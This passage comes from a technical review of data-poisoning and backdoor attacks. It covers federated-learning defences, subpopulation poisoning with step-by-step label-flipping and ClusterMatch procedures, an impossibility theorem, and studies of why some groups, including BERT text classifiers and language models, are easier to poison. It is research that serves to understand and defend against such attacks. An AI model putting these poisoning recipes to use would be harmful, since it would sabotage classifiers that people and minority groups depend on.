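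Dao and colleagues gave participants uneven mixtures of classes, which makes honest participants' updates more varied, while Obioma and colleagues divided the data evenly for the results in the table. But this difference can't easily account for the whole gap, because when Obioma and colleagues tested FLAME with a similarly uneven division against another attack, Neurotoxin, the attack's success rate was only 12%. The studies also used different server learning rates and numbers of poisoned rounds, and Obioma and colleagues limited malicious participants to 40% of any round.

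The low figures for the robust learning rate, which reverses the change to a parameter when too few participants agree on its direction, call for some caution. Dao and colleagues' 3% is the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of poisoning. The rate had peaked at 100%, and it stayed above 50% for 133 rounds after the poisoning stopped. In Obioma and colleagues' test, the method also lowered ordinary accuracy from 88% to 78%.

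FeRA, Obioma and colleagues' own defence, had the best result. The server keeps 64 images and measures how each participant's model changes the network's internal representations of them. FeRA cuts the weight of a participant's update to a tenth if these changes are unusually large, or if they are unusually uniform and the model closely resembles another participant's. Against the edge-case attack, it kept the success rate below 5% at every level of unevenness tested, with little loss of accuracy in the main comparison. However, the 64 images came from the test set, and many federated systems don't have clean images on the server. These comparisons also include no tests of FeRA by other groups.

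Multi-Krum looks weaker in both studies than in Wang and colleagues' black-box test. One likely reason is that these studies allow several malicious participants in the same round, and their updates may resemble each other. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, edge-case attacks succeeded 92% of the time without a defence. Of the seven aggregation methods Dao and colleagues tried there, including Krum and norm clipping, only the robust learning rate brought this below 88%.

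*FL-PLAS* (2025) tested a much more extreme case, in which 90% of participants were malicious. It reports that edge-case attacks had a 47% success rate with its own defence and 84–100% with six other methods. With each of the seven, the rate was higher than for what the paper calls a semantic attack.

Huang and Yang (2026), in *TASER*, also report promising results for a defence designed for groups of drones that exchange updates without a central server. It converts each update into frequencies, much as an image compressor does, and keeps only those that seem important for the main task. With 20% of participants malicious, they report attack success rates below 20% and a loss of about 5% in accuracy on CIFAR-10. Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA were largely ineffective in the same tests. Huang and Yang say that one of the two attacks they tested was Wang and colleagues', but they also describe the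 poisoned images as carrying a fixed trigger pattern, so it is unclear how far this result applies to unaltered photographs of rare planes.

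## Subpopulation poisoning and its relation to backdoors

In most of the attacks described so far, the training data held few or no correctly labelled images of the attacked group. An attacker who can only add images to a company's dataset has to overcome the effect of the correctly labelled ones. Jagielski and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of attacker. Their attack, *subpopulation poisoning*, makes a classifier fail on one group of natural images but not on the rest. They tested it in centralized training and left the group's correctly labelled images in place.

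### Measuring the damage

The attacker never sees the training set and can't alter images once the network is in use. Jagielski and colleagues assume that the attacker has a separate collection of images from the same source as the training data (an auxiliary dataset) and enough computing power to train a similar network.

A filter function *F* defines the group: *F*(*x*) is 1 if image *x* belongs to it and 0 if not. Let *f* be the network that the developer would have trained on clean data, and *f*′ the network trained on the same data plus the poisoned images. For a random image *x* with true label *y*,

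target damage = P(*f*′(*x*) ≠ *y* | *F*(*x*) = 1) − P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *F*(*x*) = 1)

collateral damage = P(*f*′(*x*) ≠ *y* | *F*(*x*) = 0) − P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *F*(*x*) = 0)

The condition after the vertical bar restricts each probability to images inside the group or outside it. Jagielski and colleagues estimate both kinds of damage from test images that were not used to train either network.

Target damage is the share of images given any wrong label, minus the clean network's error rate on the same images, whereas the attack success rate is the share given the target label. Suppose the target label is "frog" and a test set contains 100 green cars. A clean network misclassifies 10 of them, and a poisoned one classifies 60 as frogs, 20 as trucks and 20 as cars. The attack success rate is 60%, and the target damage is 80% − 10% = 70%.

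### Two ways to choose a group

*FeatureMatch* uses annotations that describe the images in more detail than the class labels do. The attacker picks a value for one or more annotations, and the group consists of every image with those values. For green cars, *F*(*x*) = 1 if the class is "car" and the colour is "green". Jagielski and colleagues tested FeatureMatch on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, with networks that predict gender. They formed groups by combining race with four age bands.

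*ClusterMatch* needs no annotations. The attacker looks for images that a network represents in similar ways:

1. The attacker runs the auxiliary images through a network and records each image's internal representation, a list of values from the last layer.
2. Principal component analysis reduces each list to ten numbers that preserve as much as possible of the variation between images.
3. The k-means algorithm sorts the images into 100 clusters. It places 100 centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.
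4. The attacker picks one cluster. *F*(*x*) = 1 for any image whose representation is closer to that cluster's centre than to the other 99.

The damage depends on which layer the attacker uses for clustering. In a small network for CIFAR-10, target damage in the five worst-hit clusters averaged 12.3% when the attacker used the last layer and 7.3% with raw pixels. The attack works best on a group that the network can separate from other images. Otherwise, the false labels also change the network's predictions outside the group.

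### Label flipping, step by step

Once the attacker has chosen a group, the simplest way to poison it is *label flipping*:

1. In the auxiliary data, the attacker finds the images that belong to the group and notes their most common class, *c*.
2. The attacker picks a different label, *t*.
3. The attacker decides how many images to poison. In the experiments, this was α times the number of clean training images in the group, with α equal to 0.5, 1 or 2, so α is the group-relative rate.
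4. The attacker takes that many of the group's images from the auxiliary data, labels them *t* and slips them into the training set.
5. The developer trains the network on everything as usual.

The poisoned images are unedited photographs with false labels. A real attacker couldn't count the group's clean training images, but could estimate their number from the auxiliary data and a guess at the training set's size.

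### Results on CIFAR-10 and UTKFace

Jagielski and colleagues used training sets of 25,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 7,000 for UTKFace. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network from scratch. They also started from VGG networks pretrained on other images and retrained either all the layers or only the last one. The table shows the target damage from ClusterMatch with label flipping, for the worst-hit cluster and averaged over the ten worst-hit clusters.

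| Dataset and network | Clusters | Average size | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | Worst | 127 | 16.1% | 17.0% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | Worst ten | 112 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, all layers | Worst | 144 | 42.6% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, all layers | Worst ten | 176 | 20.6% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| UTKFace, VGG, last layer | Worst | 40 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 55.6% |
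| UTKFace, VGG, last layer | Worst ten | 61 | 7.3% | 12.8% | 29.4% |
| UTKFace, VGG, all layers | Worst | 29 | 28.6% | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| UTKFace, VGG, all layers | Worst ten | 57 | 21.8% | 32.9% | 40.5% |

According to the paper's introduction, 126 poisoned images caused a 74% error rate in one CIFAR-10 group, while the table gives a size of 144 for the worst cluster. The two figures are compatible because the table averages sizes over the three poisoning rates, and a different cluster can be the worst at each rate. If the introduction's figure comes from a rate of 1, meaning one poisoned image per clean image in the cluster, then that cluster had 126 clean images, and the worst clusters at the other two rates would average (3 × 144 − 126) / 2 = 153. The figure could instead come from a rate of 2, where the damage also rounds to 74% and the cluster would have only 63 clean images. At either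 rate, the poisoned images made up 0.5% of the training set.

The figures for the worst clusters are probably too high. Jagielski and colleagues picked the worst of 100 clusters by their results on the test images, which favours clusters that did badly by chance. A cluster with 126 of 25,000 training images should have about 50 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The UTKFace results seem to rest on even fewer test images, since 28.6% is 2 out of 7, 45.5% is 5 out of 11, and 55.6% is 5 out of 9. The 52% average for ten CIFAR-10 clusters is firmer evidence that false labels can override correct ones, although those were also the ten most vulnerable of the 100.

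For the five worst-hit clusters at a rate of 1, collateral damage averaged only 1.3% in the retrained CIFAR-10 network and 2.9% in the corresponding UTKFace network, but far more images lie outside a cluster than inside it. In CIFAR-10, these five clusters averaged about 180 training images, which corresponds to about 72 test images, so target damage of 62% is about 45 extra errors. Collateral damage of 1.3% on the other 9,900 or so test images is about 130 errors. Some of these 130 may be due to ordinary variation between training runs. If not, most of the new errors affected images the attacker meant to leave alone.

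In most of the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker knew the design of the developer's network and used it to build the clusters, as coauthors Severi and Oprea (2021) acknowledge in their course notes *Poisoning attacks*. Yet the paper describes the attacker as knowing nothing about the network. When the attacker used another design, ResNet-50, to find clusters for the VGG network, average damage to the ten worst-hit clusters at a rate of 1 fell from 52% to 16%. The damage was also nearly the same at a rate of 0.5 (15.6%) as at a rate of 2 (15.9%). One would expect four times as many poisoned images to do more harm, so part of this damage may have another cause.

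An attacker can also try to strengthen the attack by adjusting the pixels of the poisoned images. For UTKFace networks with only the last layer retrained, label flipping at a rate of 1 caused 8.4% damage on average. A search based on the network's gradients raised this to 15.5% and took about 40 seconds. A more precise method, which uses influence functions to estimate how each change to a training image would affect the network's predictions, reached 38.6% but took 5.4 hours. When the developer retrained all the layers, the gradient search caused 18.2% damage, less than the 23.5% from label flipping alone, and the influence method was too slow to use.

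### Groups defined by race and age

Of the two methods, FeatureMatch is closer to an attribute trigger. In the UTKFace network with only the last layer retrained, the easiest group to attack was Latino or Middle Eastern people over 60. Accuracy for this group fell from 100% to 60%, and the paper's introduction gives the number of poisoned images as 12, or 0.17% of the training set. For white people aged 30 to 45, accuracy fell by 15.2%. The drop for the worst-affected group was exactly 40% at all three poisoning rates, which suggests that the test group was very small, perhaps five people with two misclassified.

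Jagielski and colleagues say that ClusterMatch tends to work better than FeatureMatch. For this network, the two methods did similar average damage to their five worst-hit groups at lower rates: 9% at a rate of 0.5 and 13–14% at a rate of 1. ClusterMatch did better only at a rate of 2, where its average damage was 33.5%, compared with 19.2% for FeatureMatch.

The network received only the pixels of each photograph, not the subject's race or age. The attack can still work on groups defined by race and age because a network that learns to predict gender also learns visual features related to both. An attacker could use this attack to make a system unreliable for one minority while its overall accuracy stays about the same.

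A 2019 workshop version of the work tested the attack on a network that used census records to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Jagielski and colleagues formed groups by race, gender and education. Five of the six groups easiest to attack were white men with little education, whose incomes the poisoned network overestimated. The sixth was highly educated white women, whose incomes it underestimated. The researchers think the attack exploited biases already in the data.

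### Tests of defences

Two of the defences that Jagielski and colleagues tested, TRIM and SEVER, remove suspicious training examples and retrain. TRIM trains a network, discards the examples with the highest loss and starts again, up to five times. SEVER looks for examples with unusual gradients. Jagielski and colleagues gave both defences the exact number of images the attacker had added, which a real developer wouldn't know. The table gives the target damage in four UTKFace clusters at a rate of 2.

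| Cluster | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | −2% | 17% |
| 2 | 31% | 6% | 17% |
| 3 | 29% | 19% | 18% |
| 4 | 24% | 26% | 18% |

TRIM almost completely repaired the first two clusters but did little for the third and nothing for the fourth. It relies on poisoned images having a high loss, which is true only while the network still favours the correct label. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate the problem with three groups of 20 points each, adding 30 poisoned points to one group. The model learns the false labels in that group, so the correctly labelled points there have the highest loss. TRIM then discards those points, which makes the attack stronger.

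Defences against ordinary backdoors did no better. On the worst-hit UTKFace cluster at a poisoning rate of 1, activation clustering found every poisoned image but also discarded a quarter of the training set. Target damage fell only from 22% to 19%, and accuracy outside the cluster dropped by 3.8 points. Spectral Signatures found 45% of the poisoned images, but target damage rose to 29%.

### Attacks on images chosen in advance

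*Targeted poisoning* aims to make a network misclassify inputs the attacker has picked in advance, often just one. Witches' Brew (Geiping et al., 2021), one such attack, slightly alters training images so that training on them moves the network's parameters in much the same direction as training on the target input with the wrong label would.

Jagielski and colleagues used Witches' Brew to attack sets of 30 CIFAR-10 images at once, each set from a single class. In half of the 48 attacks, all 30 images came from the same ClusterMatch cluster, and in the other half the researchers picked them at random from the class. Each attack altered 500 training images. The table gives the share of the 30 targets that the network misclassified.

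| Attacks included | Random targets | Targets from one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful | 30.0% | 95.1% |
| Average of the best five | 15.3% | 38.2% |
| Average of the best ten | 11.4% | 26.4% |
| Average of all 24 | 7.2% | 13.4% |

Choosing targets from one cluster nearly doubled the average success rate, but the typical attack still changed only about four of the 30 predictions, and the 95% figure comes from a single exceptional case.

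A similar difference appeared when the attacker used influence functions to alter one training image and change the predictions for 30 photographs of dogs. For the best five of ten attacks, the average success rate was 60% when the photographs came from one cluster and 24% when they were chosen at random. The attack algorithm was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the targets. A change that affects the prediction for one image apparently tends to affect the predictions for others in its cluster too.

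### Feldman's model of rare groups

If a network treats a whole group alike, an attacker who adds enough false labels should be able to change its prediction for the whole group. Jagielski and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem, which simplifies a model that Feldman (2019) introduced in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*

In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, and all members of a subpopulation have the same label. The class "bird", for example, includes many species, photographed from different angles and in different surroundings. A few subpopulations are common, while a long tail of others are so rare that a dataset may contain only one example of each, or none. The learning algorithm isn't given these frequencies in advance, and it may be unable to predict a subpopulation's label without a training example from that subpopulation.

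Feldman also assumes *coupling*, which means that a model's predictions for members of the same subpopulation tend to match. This holds for linear classifiers when the data have many dimensions and the subpopulations are different enough from one another. Feldman argues that it probably holds for neural networks too, because their last layers behave somewhat like linear classifiers and nearest-neighbour methods.

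For a training example *xᵢ* with label *yᵢ*, Feldman defines memorization as

P(the model predicts *yᵢ* for *xᵢ* after training with the example) − P(it predicts *yᵢ* for *xᵢ* after training without it)

A label counts as memorized if this difference is large, such as above 0.5. Feldman proves that when many subpopulations are rare, an algorithm has to memorize labels to get close to the lowest possible error. When a subpopulation has only one training example, memorizing its label helps with new images if the subpopulation makes up roughly one in *n* of all images, where *n* is the size of the dataset, but does almost no good if it is far rarer. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the algorithm does best to memorize the label in both.

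Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the *i*-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and an algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

The same reasoning applies to false labels. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, states that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare subpopulations. A single poisoned image could therefore determine how the model labels a whole group if the dataset contains no clean images of that group. If there are many clean images, the algorithm can infer the correct label from them and does not need to memorize the false one.

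### The impossibility theorem

Jagielski and colleagues consider a dataset of *n* examples from *k* subpopulations that don't overlap, with two possible labels. They call a learning algorithm *locally dependent* if the label it gives a subpopulation depends only on the training labels within it. Their theorem covers locally dependent algorithms that make as few errors as possible on the training data, and it has two parts:

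- An attacker can add at most *n*/*k* poisoned examples such that every algorithm of this kind has less than a 50% chance of returning the same classifier as before.
- If the smallest subpopulation makes up a fraction *w* of the distribution, an attack with fewer than 2*wn* examples is enough, with probability at least 1 − exp(−*wn*/2).

The proof relies on counting labels. To make as few errors as possible, the algorithm must give each subpopulation its most common training label. Suppose a subpopulation has *s* training examples, all labelled "car", and the attacker adds *m* more examples from it labelled "frog". The algorithm changes its prediction to "frog" when *m* exceeds *s*, so *s* + 1 poisoned examples are enough. Even a more sophisticated algorithm could not correct this without outside information, because it would receive the same data if the "frog" labels were correct and the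 attacker had added the examples labelled "car".

The attacker chooses the subpopulation with the fewest examples, which has at most *n*/*k* because the total would otherwise exceed *n*. In the published proof, the attacker adds only *s* poisoned examples, which produces a tie, so the attack may need one more than the theorem states. The attacker needs fewer if some clean labels are already wrong. For example, if 90 examples are labelled "car" and 10 are labelled "frog", 81 more examples labelled "frog" are enough for a majority.

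The second part follows because a random dataset contains about *wn* examples of the smallest subpopulation and is unlikely to contain more than twice that many. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of 1,000 data points in five subpopulations, the smallest with a weight of 1%. The first part of the theorem allows for up to 200 poisoned examples, while under the second part 20 are enough with a probability of 99.3%. The usual Chernoff bound gives exp(−*wn*/3) instead of exp(−*wn*/2), so the guaranteed probability should be 96%, but the argument still works.

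In this model, a group-relative rate just above 100% always changes the group's label, no matter how many other images the developer collects. Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons why this may not hold in practice. First, a real network may not treat each subpopulation as a unit. In their experiments, some groups were hard to attack, and none fell to 0% accuracy even at a rate of 200%. Second, the theorem applies only to automatic defences. People could detect an attack with a varied, carefully labelled set of validation images, though they would need to know which groups an attacker might choose.

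In the worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters, the retrained VGG network did not follow a strict majority vote. Under such a vote, target damage in a correctly labelled cluster would be zero at a rate of 0.5, which is half as many images as the theorem requires, and 100% at a rate of 2, which is twice as many. The actual damage at these rates was 43% and 74%, respectively.

Evidence on Feldman's broader model is also mixed. In follow-up experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking images where removing one from training made the network much less accurate on the other. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory to combinations of rare features. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical results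 apply to typical datasets.

### When a subpopulation attack is a backdoor

A FeatureMatch attack on green cars that labels every poisoned image "frog" is an attribute-triggered backdoor, because its trigger is a natural attribute, its target label is fixed, and it works on unaltered images. The standard subpopulation attack counts any increase in error within the group as success, so the attacker benefits equally whether the network classifies a green car as a truck or a frog.

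In the 2019 version, the attacker gave each poisoned record the opposite of its true label, so a group that contained both labels had no single target label. The later version uses one wrong label for each group, which should push most errors towards that label. But Jagielski and colleagues report only how many images the network got wrong, not how many received the attacker's label, so their CIFAR-10 figures don't show attack success rates.

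ClusterMatch also differs from a backdoor in that a cluster need not match any attribute a person could name. Feldman says the same of subpopulations in general, describing them as products of how the learning algorithm represents the data. One UTKFace cluster consisted mostly of older white men. Another mixed bearded men with men who had darker skin, and possibly some white men in poor light. An attacker who wants to sabotage a system can use such a cluster, but one who wants a particular car or person to be misclassified may be unable to tell by eye whether that target belongs to the cluster. To check, the attacker would have to run a photograph of the target through a similar network and find the nearest cluster centre.

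Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, distinguish the attacks differently, saying that backdoors generalize to new inputs, whereas targeted and subpopulation attacks aim only to memorize training data. For subpopulation attacks, Jagielski and colleagues' results contradict this. They measured all damage to the target subpopulations on held-out images, which a network that had merely memorized the poisoned images would have classified as accurately as before. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite a 2022 overview of poisoning for their claim, not the experiments themselves. Jagielski and colleagues had made much the same complaint about the federated green-car backdoor, whose test set of three images was too small to show whether it generalized.

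In Feldman's model, memorization can also contribute to generalization. If predictions within a subpopulation are coupled, a network that memorizes one false label will tend to make the same mistake on new images from that subpopulation.

The description fits targeted poisoning better, because that attack is meant to change the prediction for a specific image and not for others like it. Formally, targeted poisoning is a subpopulation attack with a filter that selects only one image. An availability attack is the opposite extreme, with a filter that selects every image. Backdoors with a pixel-pattern trigger don't fit on this scale, because they affect images that somebody has altered.

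| Attack | Images affected | Wrong label | Altered in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | One or a few that the attacker has picked | Usually fixed | No |
| ClusterMatch | Those with similar internal representations | Any | No |
| Attribute-triggered backdoor | Those with a natural attribute | Fixed | No |
| Pixel-pattern backdoor | Those with an added pattern | Fixed | Yes |
| Availability attack | As many as possible | Any | No |

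A narrower attack doesn't necessarily need fewer poisoned images. Citing earlier work, Jagielski and colleagues say that changing the prediction for a single test image takes about 50 poisoned images when the network is trained from scratch. Their own attack on a whole CIFAR-10 cluster used 126, but on a pretrained network. Targeted attacks such as Witches' Brew are also harder because they keep the poisoned images' correct labels.

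Jagielski and colleagues also say that backdoor attacks need to poison a fairly large part of the training data, such as 10% or 20%. This is too high as a general rule, since Chen and colleagues' attack using pasted sunglasses needed to poison less than 0.01%.

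## Why some groups of images are cheaper to poison than others

Jagielski and colleagues' attack severely damaged some groups and barely affected others, even when the number of poisoned images was the same relative to group size. They did not test why, but two later studies did. Those studies seem to disagree about whether group size matters, mostly because they measure the attacker's effort differently.

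### Thousands of attacks on linear models

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) started with 1,430 artificial datasets simple enough to plot. Each contained two classes of points in a plane, and the datasets varied in the distance between the classes and the share of random labels. They split each dataset into 16 clusters and treated the points of one class in each cluster as a group. They also used Adult, a set of US census records, for the income prediction task that Jagielski and colleagues attacked in 2019. For Adult, they defined groups by up to three attributes, such as occupation and sex, and included only people who earned $50,000 or less.

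The models were linear support vector machines, which compute a weighted sum of an input's features and predict one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. With two features, the boundary between the classes is a straight line. Training can only shift or tilt that line, so the model can't make an exception for one cluster.

The attacker in this study can invent both the features and the label of a poisoned point, which somebody mislabelling real photographs cannot do. The attack works as follows:

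1. The attacker builds target models that misclassify at least half of the group but have as low a loss as possible on the clean data.
2. The attacker trains a model on the current data and finds the point where its loss exceeds a target model's loss by the most.
3. The attacker adds this point to the training data, retrains and repeats the search.
4. The attack stops when the model misclassifies at least half of the group's test points.

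Rose and colleagues chose one half because a few outliers often determined how much poison was needed to misclassify the whole group. They measured the amount of poison as the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean training points, which is slightly higher than the poison share. After excluding groups that the clean model already got wrong, they had 12,317 artificial groups and 2,736 groups of census records.

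When the two classes were hard to separate, poisoning any group took fairly few poisoned points. In one such dataset, the group that needed the most took 70 poisoned points for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. When the classes were easy to separate, groups needed more poisoned points, and the number varied much more between groups. In one dataset, it ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the number of clean points.

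### The loss difference

Group size did not predict the cost, and neither did the clean model's accuracy or loss on the group. Only one of the four properties that Rose and colleagues tested had a strong correlation with it, in both the artificial and the census data:

loss difference = target model's loss on the clean data − clean model's loss on the clean data

The difference has two parts, the rise in loss on the group itself and the rise on all other clean data. A group at the edge of its class takes fewer poisoned points because the boundary can move past it without affecting much else. A group in the middle takes more because any boundary that misclassifies it also misclassifies many of its neighbours, whose correct labels counteract the poisoned points. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, a 2022 companion article by the same researchers, shows a central group that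 took more than 800 poisoned points.

The correlation may partly reflect the choice of attack. In theory, this attack's algorithm approaches its target model faster when the loss difference is small, so some correlation is expected. Another attack might rank the groups differently, although the one alternative that Rose and colleagues tried never needed fewer points.

Two groups of census records with similar descriptions required very different amounts of poisoned data. Both consisted of women in clerical jobs, and the clean model classified both perfectly. The first group, whose relationship status was "not in family", made up 1.3% of the training data. Poisoning it took records equal to 7% of the training data, or about five for each member of the group. The second group, listed as "unmarried", made up 1.1% of the training data and took only 2%, or about two poisoned records per member.

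Rose and colleagues looked for a more meaningful property that might explain such gaps. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, a group tended to be easier to poison if a larger share of people with the same attributes earned over $50,000. These people already have the label the attacker wants, so they help move the boundary. But the difficulty still varied widely among groups where this share was between 20% and 30%.

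### Larger models

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, asked whether larger models are easier to attack. They generalize the locally dependent algorithms of Jagielski and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which always treat a group as a unit. An algorithm is *δ-local* if, for every training example *x*,

TV(prediction for *x*, prediction for a random member of *x*'s group) ≤ δ

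TV is the total variation distance. With two labels, it is the difference between the probabilities of predicting a given label in the two cases. If δ is 0, relabelling just over half of a group changes the prediction for the whole group. The paper's theorem covers only this case, and it allows the attacker to relabel about twice as many examples as the group is expected to have. The proof needs only a little more than half of them.

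Gupta and colleagues expect larger networks to have a smaller δ because they memorize more, but they did not measure δ. To illustrate the idea, they poisoned one of several clusters of points in a plane. The decision boundary of a linear model hardly moved, while that of a two-layer network with 300 nodes bent around the poisoned cluster.

They then ran 1,626 attacks on real data, each relabelling part of one group. The last two columns of the table show how much more target damage the attacks did to the largest models than to the smallest at group-relative rates of 100% and 200% (half and two-thirds of the group relabelled).

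| Dataset | Task | Models | Extra damage at 100% | Extra damage at 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 32,561 records | Predict income | Logistic regression and small neural networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments, 269,037 comments | Detect toxic comments | Four sizes of the BERT language model | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA, 162,770 photographs | Predict gender | ResNets with 11, 26 and 45 million parameters | 0% | 22% |

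The effect of model size was weakest for photographs, and it disappeared at a rate of 100%. However, the largest ResNet had only four times as many parameters as the smallest, so a wider range of sizes might have shown a larger effect. Another study of text, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), reports that a fixed number of poisoned samples still worked in larger language models trained on more data.

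Model size mattered most for mid-sized groups. One group in CivilComments consisted of 314 non-toxic comments mentioning Buddhists. At a rate of 200%, the damage to this group was 2% in the smallest BERT model and 82% in a larger one. For the largest groups, damage differed between models by only 2 percentage points in CivilComments and 1 point in CelebA. The smallest groups were hard to poison in any model, with average damage of 4% in CivilComments and 9% in CelebA.

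CelebA had only nine groups, and none had between 568 and 3,311 photographs, so the experiment can't show at what size a group becomes vulnerable. The attack also differed from a backdoor. Gupta and colleagues did not define the groups by gender, and they gave each relabelled photograph the opposite of its true label, so in a group with both men and women, the network would have had to learn to reverse its usual answer. A backdoor with one target label is probably easier to learn, so these results may understate the risk from attribute triggers.

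### Why the studies disagree about group size

Gupta and colleagues poisoned groups at a fixed rate and found that larger groups generally suffered more damage. Rose and colleagues instead counted the poisoned points needed to cause a fixed amount of damage, and found no clear relationship between that number and group size. At a rate of 200%, Gupta and colleagues' attacker relabelled about 209 of the 314 comments mentioning Buddhists, and about 3,700 comments in a group of 5,541. The larger group suffered more damage on average (79% compared with 48%), but it also received about 18 times as many false labels.

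Both results could hold if an attack needs some minimum number of poisoned examples. Suppose 300 are enough for any group. A group with 100 clean examples would then need a poisoning rate of 300%, while one with 3,000 would need 10%. An experiment that poisons both groups at the same rate would make the smaller one look safer, even though the same number of poisoned examples would be enough to attack either.

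Results for chest X-rays also depend on the measure. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) relabelled pneumonia cases as healthy in 17 groups defined by age and sex. In all three network designs, people under 20 (6% of the training images) were the most vulnerable age group and people aged 40 to 60 (44%) were the least, excluding patients over 80, who were too few to judge. Across all the groups, however, the rank correlation between size and vulnerability was −0.89 by one measure of vulnerability and +0.34 (not statistically significant) by another. Kulkarni and colleagues' preferred measure compares errors in the group with errors overall. Errors in a large group also raise the overall error rate, which makes the group look less vulnerable.

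Both main studies found that size alone is a poor guide to how easily a group can be poisoned, since groups of similar size can respond very differently. The loss difference may also explain why flexible networks are easier to attack. A straight boundary must often misclassify a group's neighbours along with the group, but a network that can bend its boundary may avoid this. Loss on other data would then rise only slightly, and the main remaining obstacle would be the group's own correctly labelled images. If so, the loss difference matters in deep networks too, but group size could matter more than in Rose and colleagues' linear models.

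### Groups that a network can tell apart

Gupta and colleagues suspected that attacks did less damage on photographs than on census records because the network had to infer the attributes from the pixels, whereas a census record lists them. But their datasets also differed in task, model and type of group. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test because it uses the same network and task throughout.

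They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish dense from non-dense breast tissue on mammograms. To simulate labelling errors, they took one group at a time and relabelled as non-dense 30% of its patients in the less dense of the two "dense" categories. Three groups were defined by scanner maker, and a network could tell them apart perfectly. For comparison, they also divided the images at random into three equal groups, which a network could not tell apart. The table shows the share of dense images in the mislabelled group that the network still recognized as dense.

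| Mislabelled group | Share of all images | Clean labels | 30% relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm scanners | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% |
| GE scanners | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% |
| Hologic scanners | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% |
| Random third | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% |

Errors in the Fujifilm labels barely affected the network's accuracy on dense images from the other two makers. The random third had far more mislabelled images than the other two thirds, but the network was no less accurate on it because it could not link the errors to that group.

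The Fujifilm result does not mean that 30% is enough to plant a reliable backdoor, because the network still recognized three-quarters of the group's dense images. Part of the drop also comes from the cut-off between "dense" and "non-dense". Stanley and colleagues used one cut-off for all scanners, and it depended mostly on the Hologic images, so even a moderate shift in the Fujifilm scores pushed many images below it. Scanner makers are also easier to tell apart than many natural attributes would be. In the chest X-rays, where neighbouring age groups presumably look alike, relabelling patients aged 60 to 80 also increased errors for those aged 40 to 60.

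In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a network's representation contains little information about the attribute. They used a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, to turn each chest CT scan into a list of 1,408 numbers, then trained linear classifiers on these lists to predict lung cancer. When they flipped the labels of all the men, the gap between the sexes in the share of cancers detected rose to nearly 100 percentage points. After they transformed the lists to remove most of the information about sex, the gap never exceeded 4.6 points, however many labels they flipped. A small gap doesn't prove that a classifier is safe, since it could be missing most cancers in both sexes. But the contrast is what one would expect if an attack needs a representation that distinguishes the group.

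### From linear models to deep image classifiers

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, offer some evidence that an idea like the loss difference works in deep image classifiers. They studied attacks on single CIFAR-10 images, not groups, and the attacker altered the pixels of training images without changing their labels. Their *poisoning distance* measures how far a clean network is from one that makes the desired mistake:

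δ = the smallest step η > 0 for which *f*(*x*; *w* − η*g*) = *t*

Here *w* stands for the clean network's parameters, *x* for the attacked image and *t* for the attacker's label. The gradient *g* is the rate at which the loss on that label changes with the parameters, so changing the parameters by −η*g* makes the label more likely. (This δ is unrelated to Gupta and colleagues'.) Attacks succeeded more often when the distance was short, with some exceptions.

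How consistently networks classified an image correctly during clean training also helped predict its vulnerability. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each one classified an image correctly over 40 passes through the data. For airplanes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistently classified images and 94% of the time on the least consistently classified. The network's final confidence did not predict vulnerability, much as clean loss had not in the linear models. However, consistency was not a reliable predictor on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each.

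Linear models may also make attacks look more expensive than they are in deep networks. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compare a linear classifier with a simple model that can learn a new feature during training. For a fixed success rate and a small fraction π of poisoned examples, the necessary strength of the trigger is proportional to

- π^(−1/2) in the linear model;
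- π^(−1/4) in the model that learns the feature.

With a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger would have to be ten times as strong in the linear model but only about three times as strong in the other model. An attacker can't adjust the strength of a natural attribute, so it is more useful here to calculate how many poisoned images a given strength requires. If one attribute stood out twice as much as another, it would need a quarter as many poisoned images in the linear model and a sixteenth as many in the other. The theory is only an analogy for an attribute like green paint, because it assumes that every poisoned example is shifted by the same amount in the same direction. In tests on small image datasets, Seddik and Seddik also found that networks that learned their features needed a weaker trigger than networks with fixed features.

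### Rarity and visibility of a named attribute

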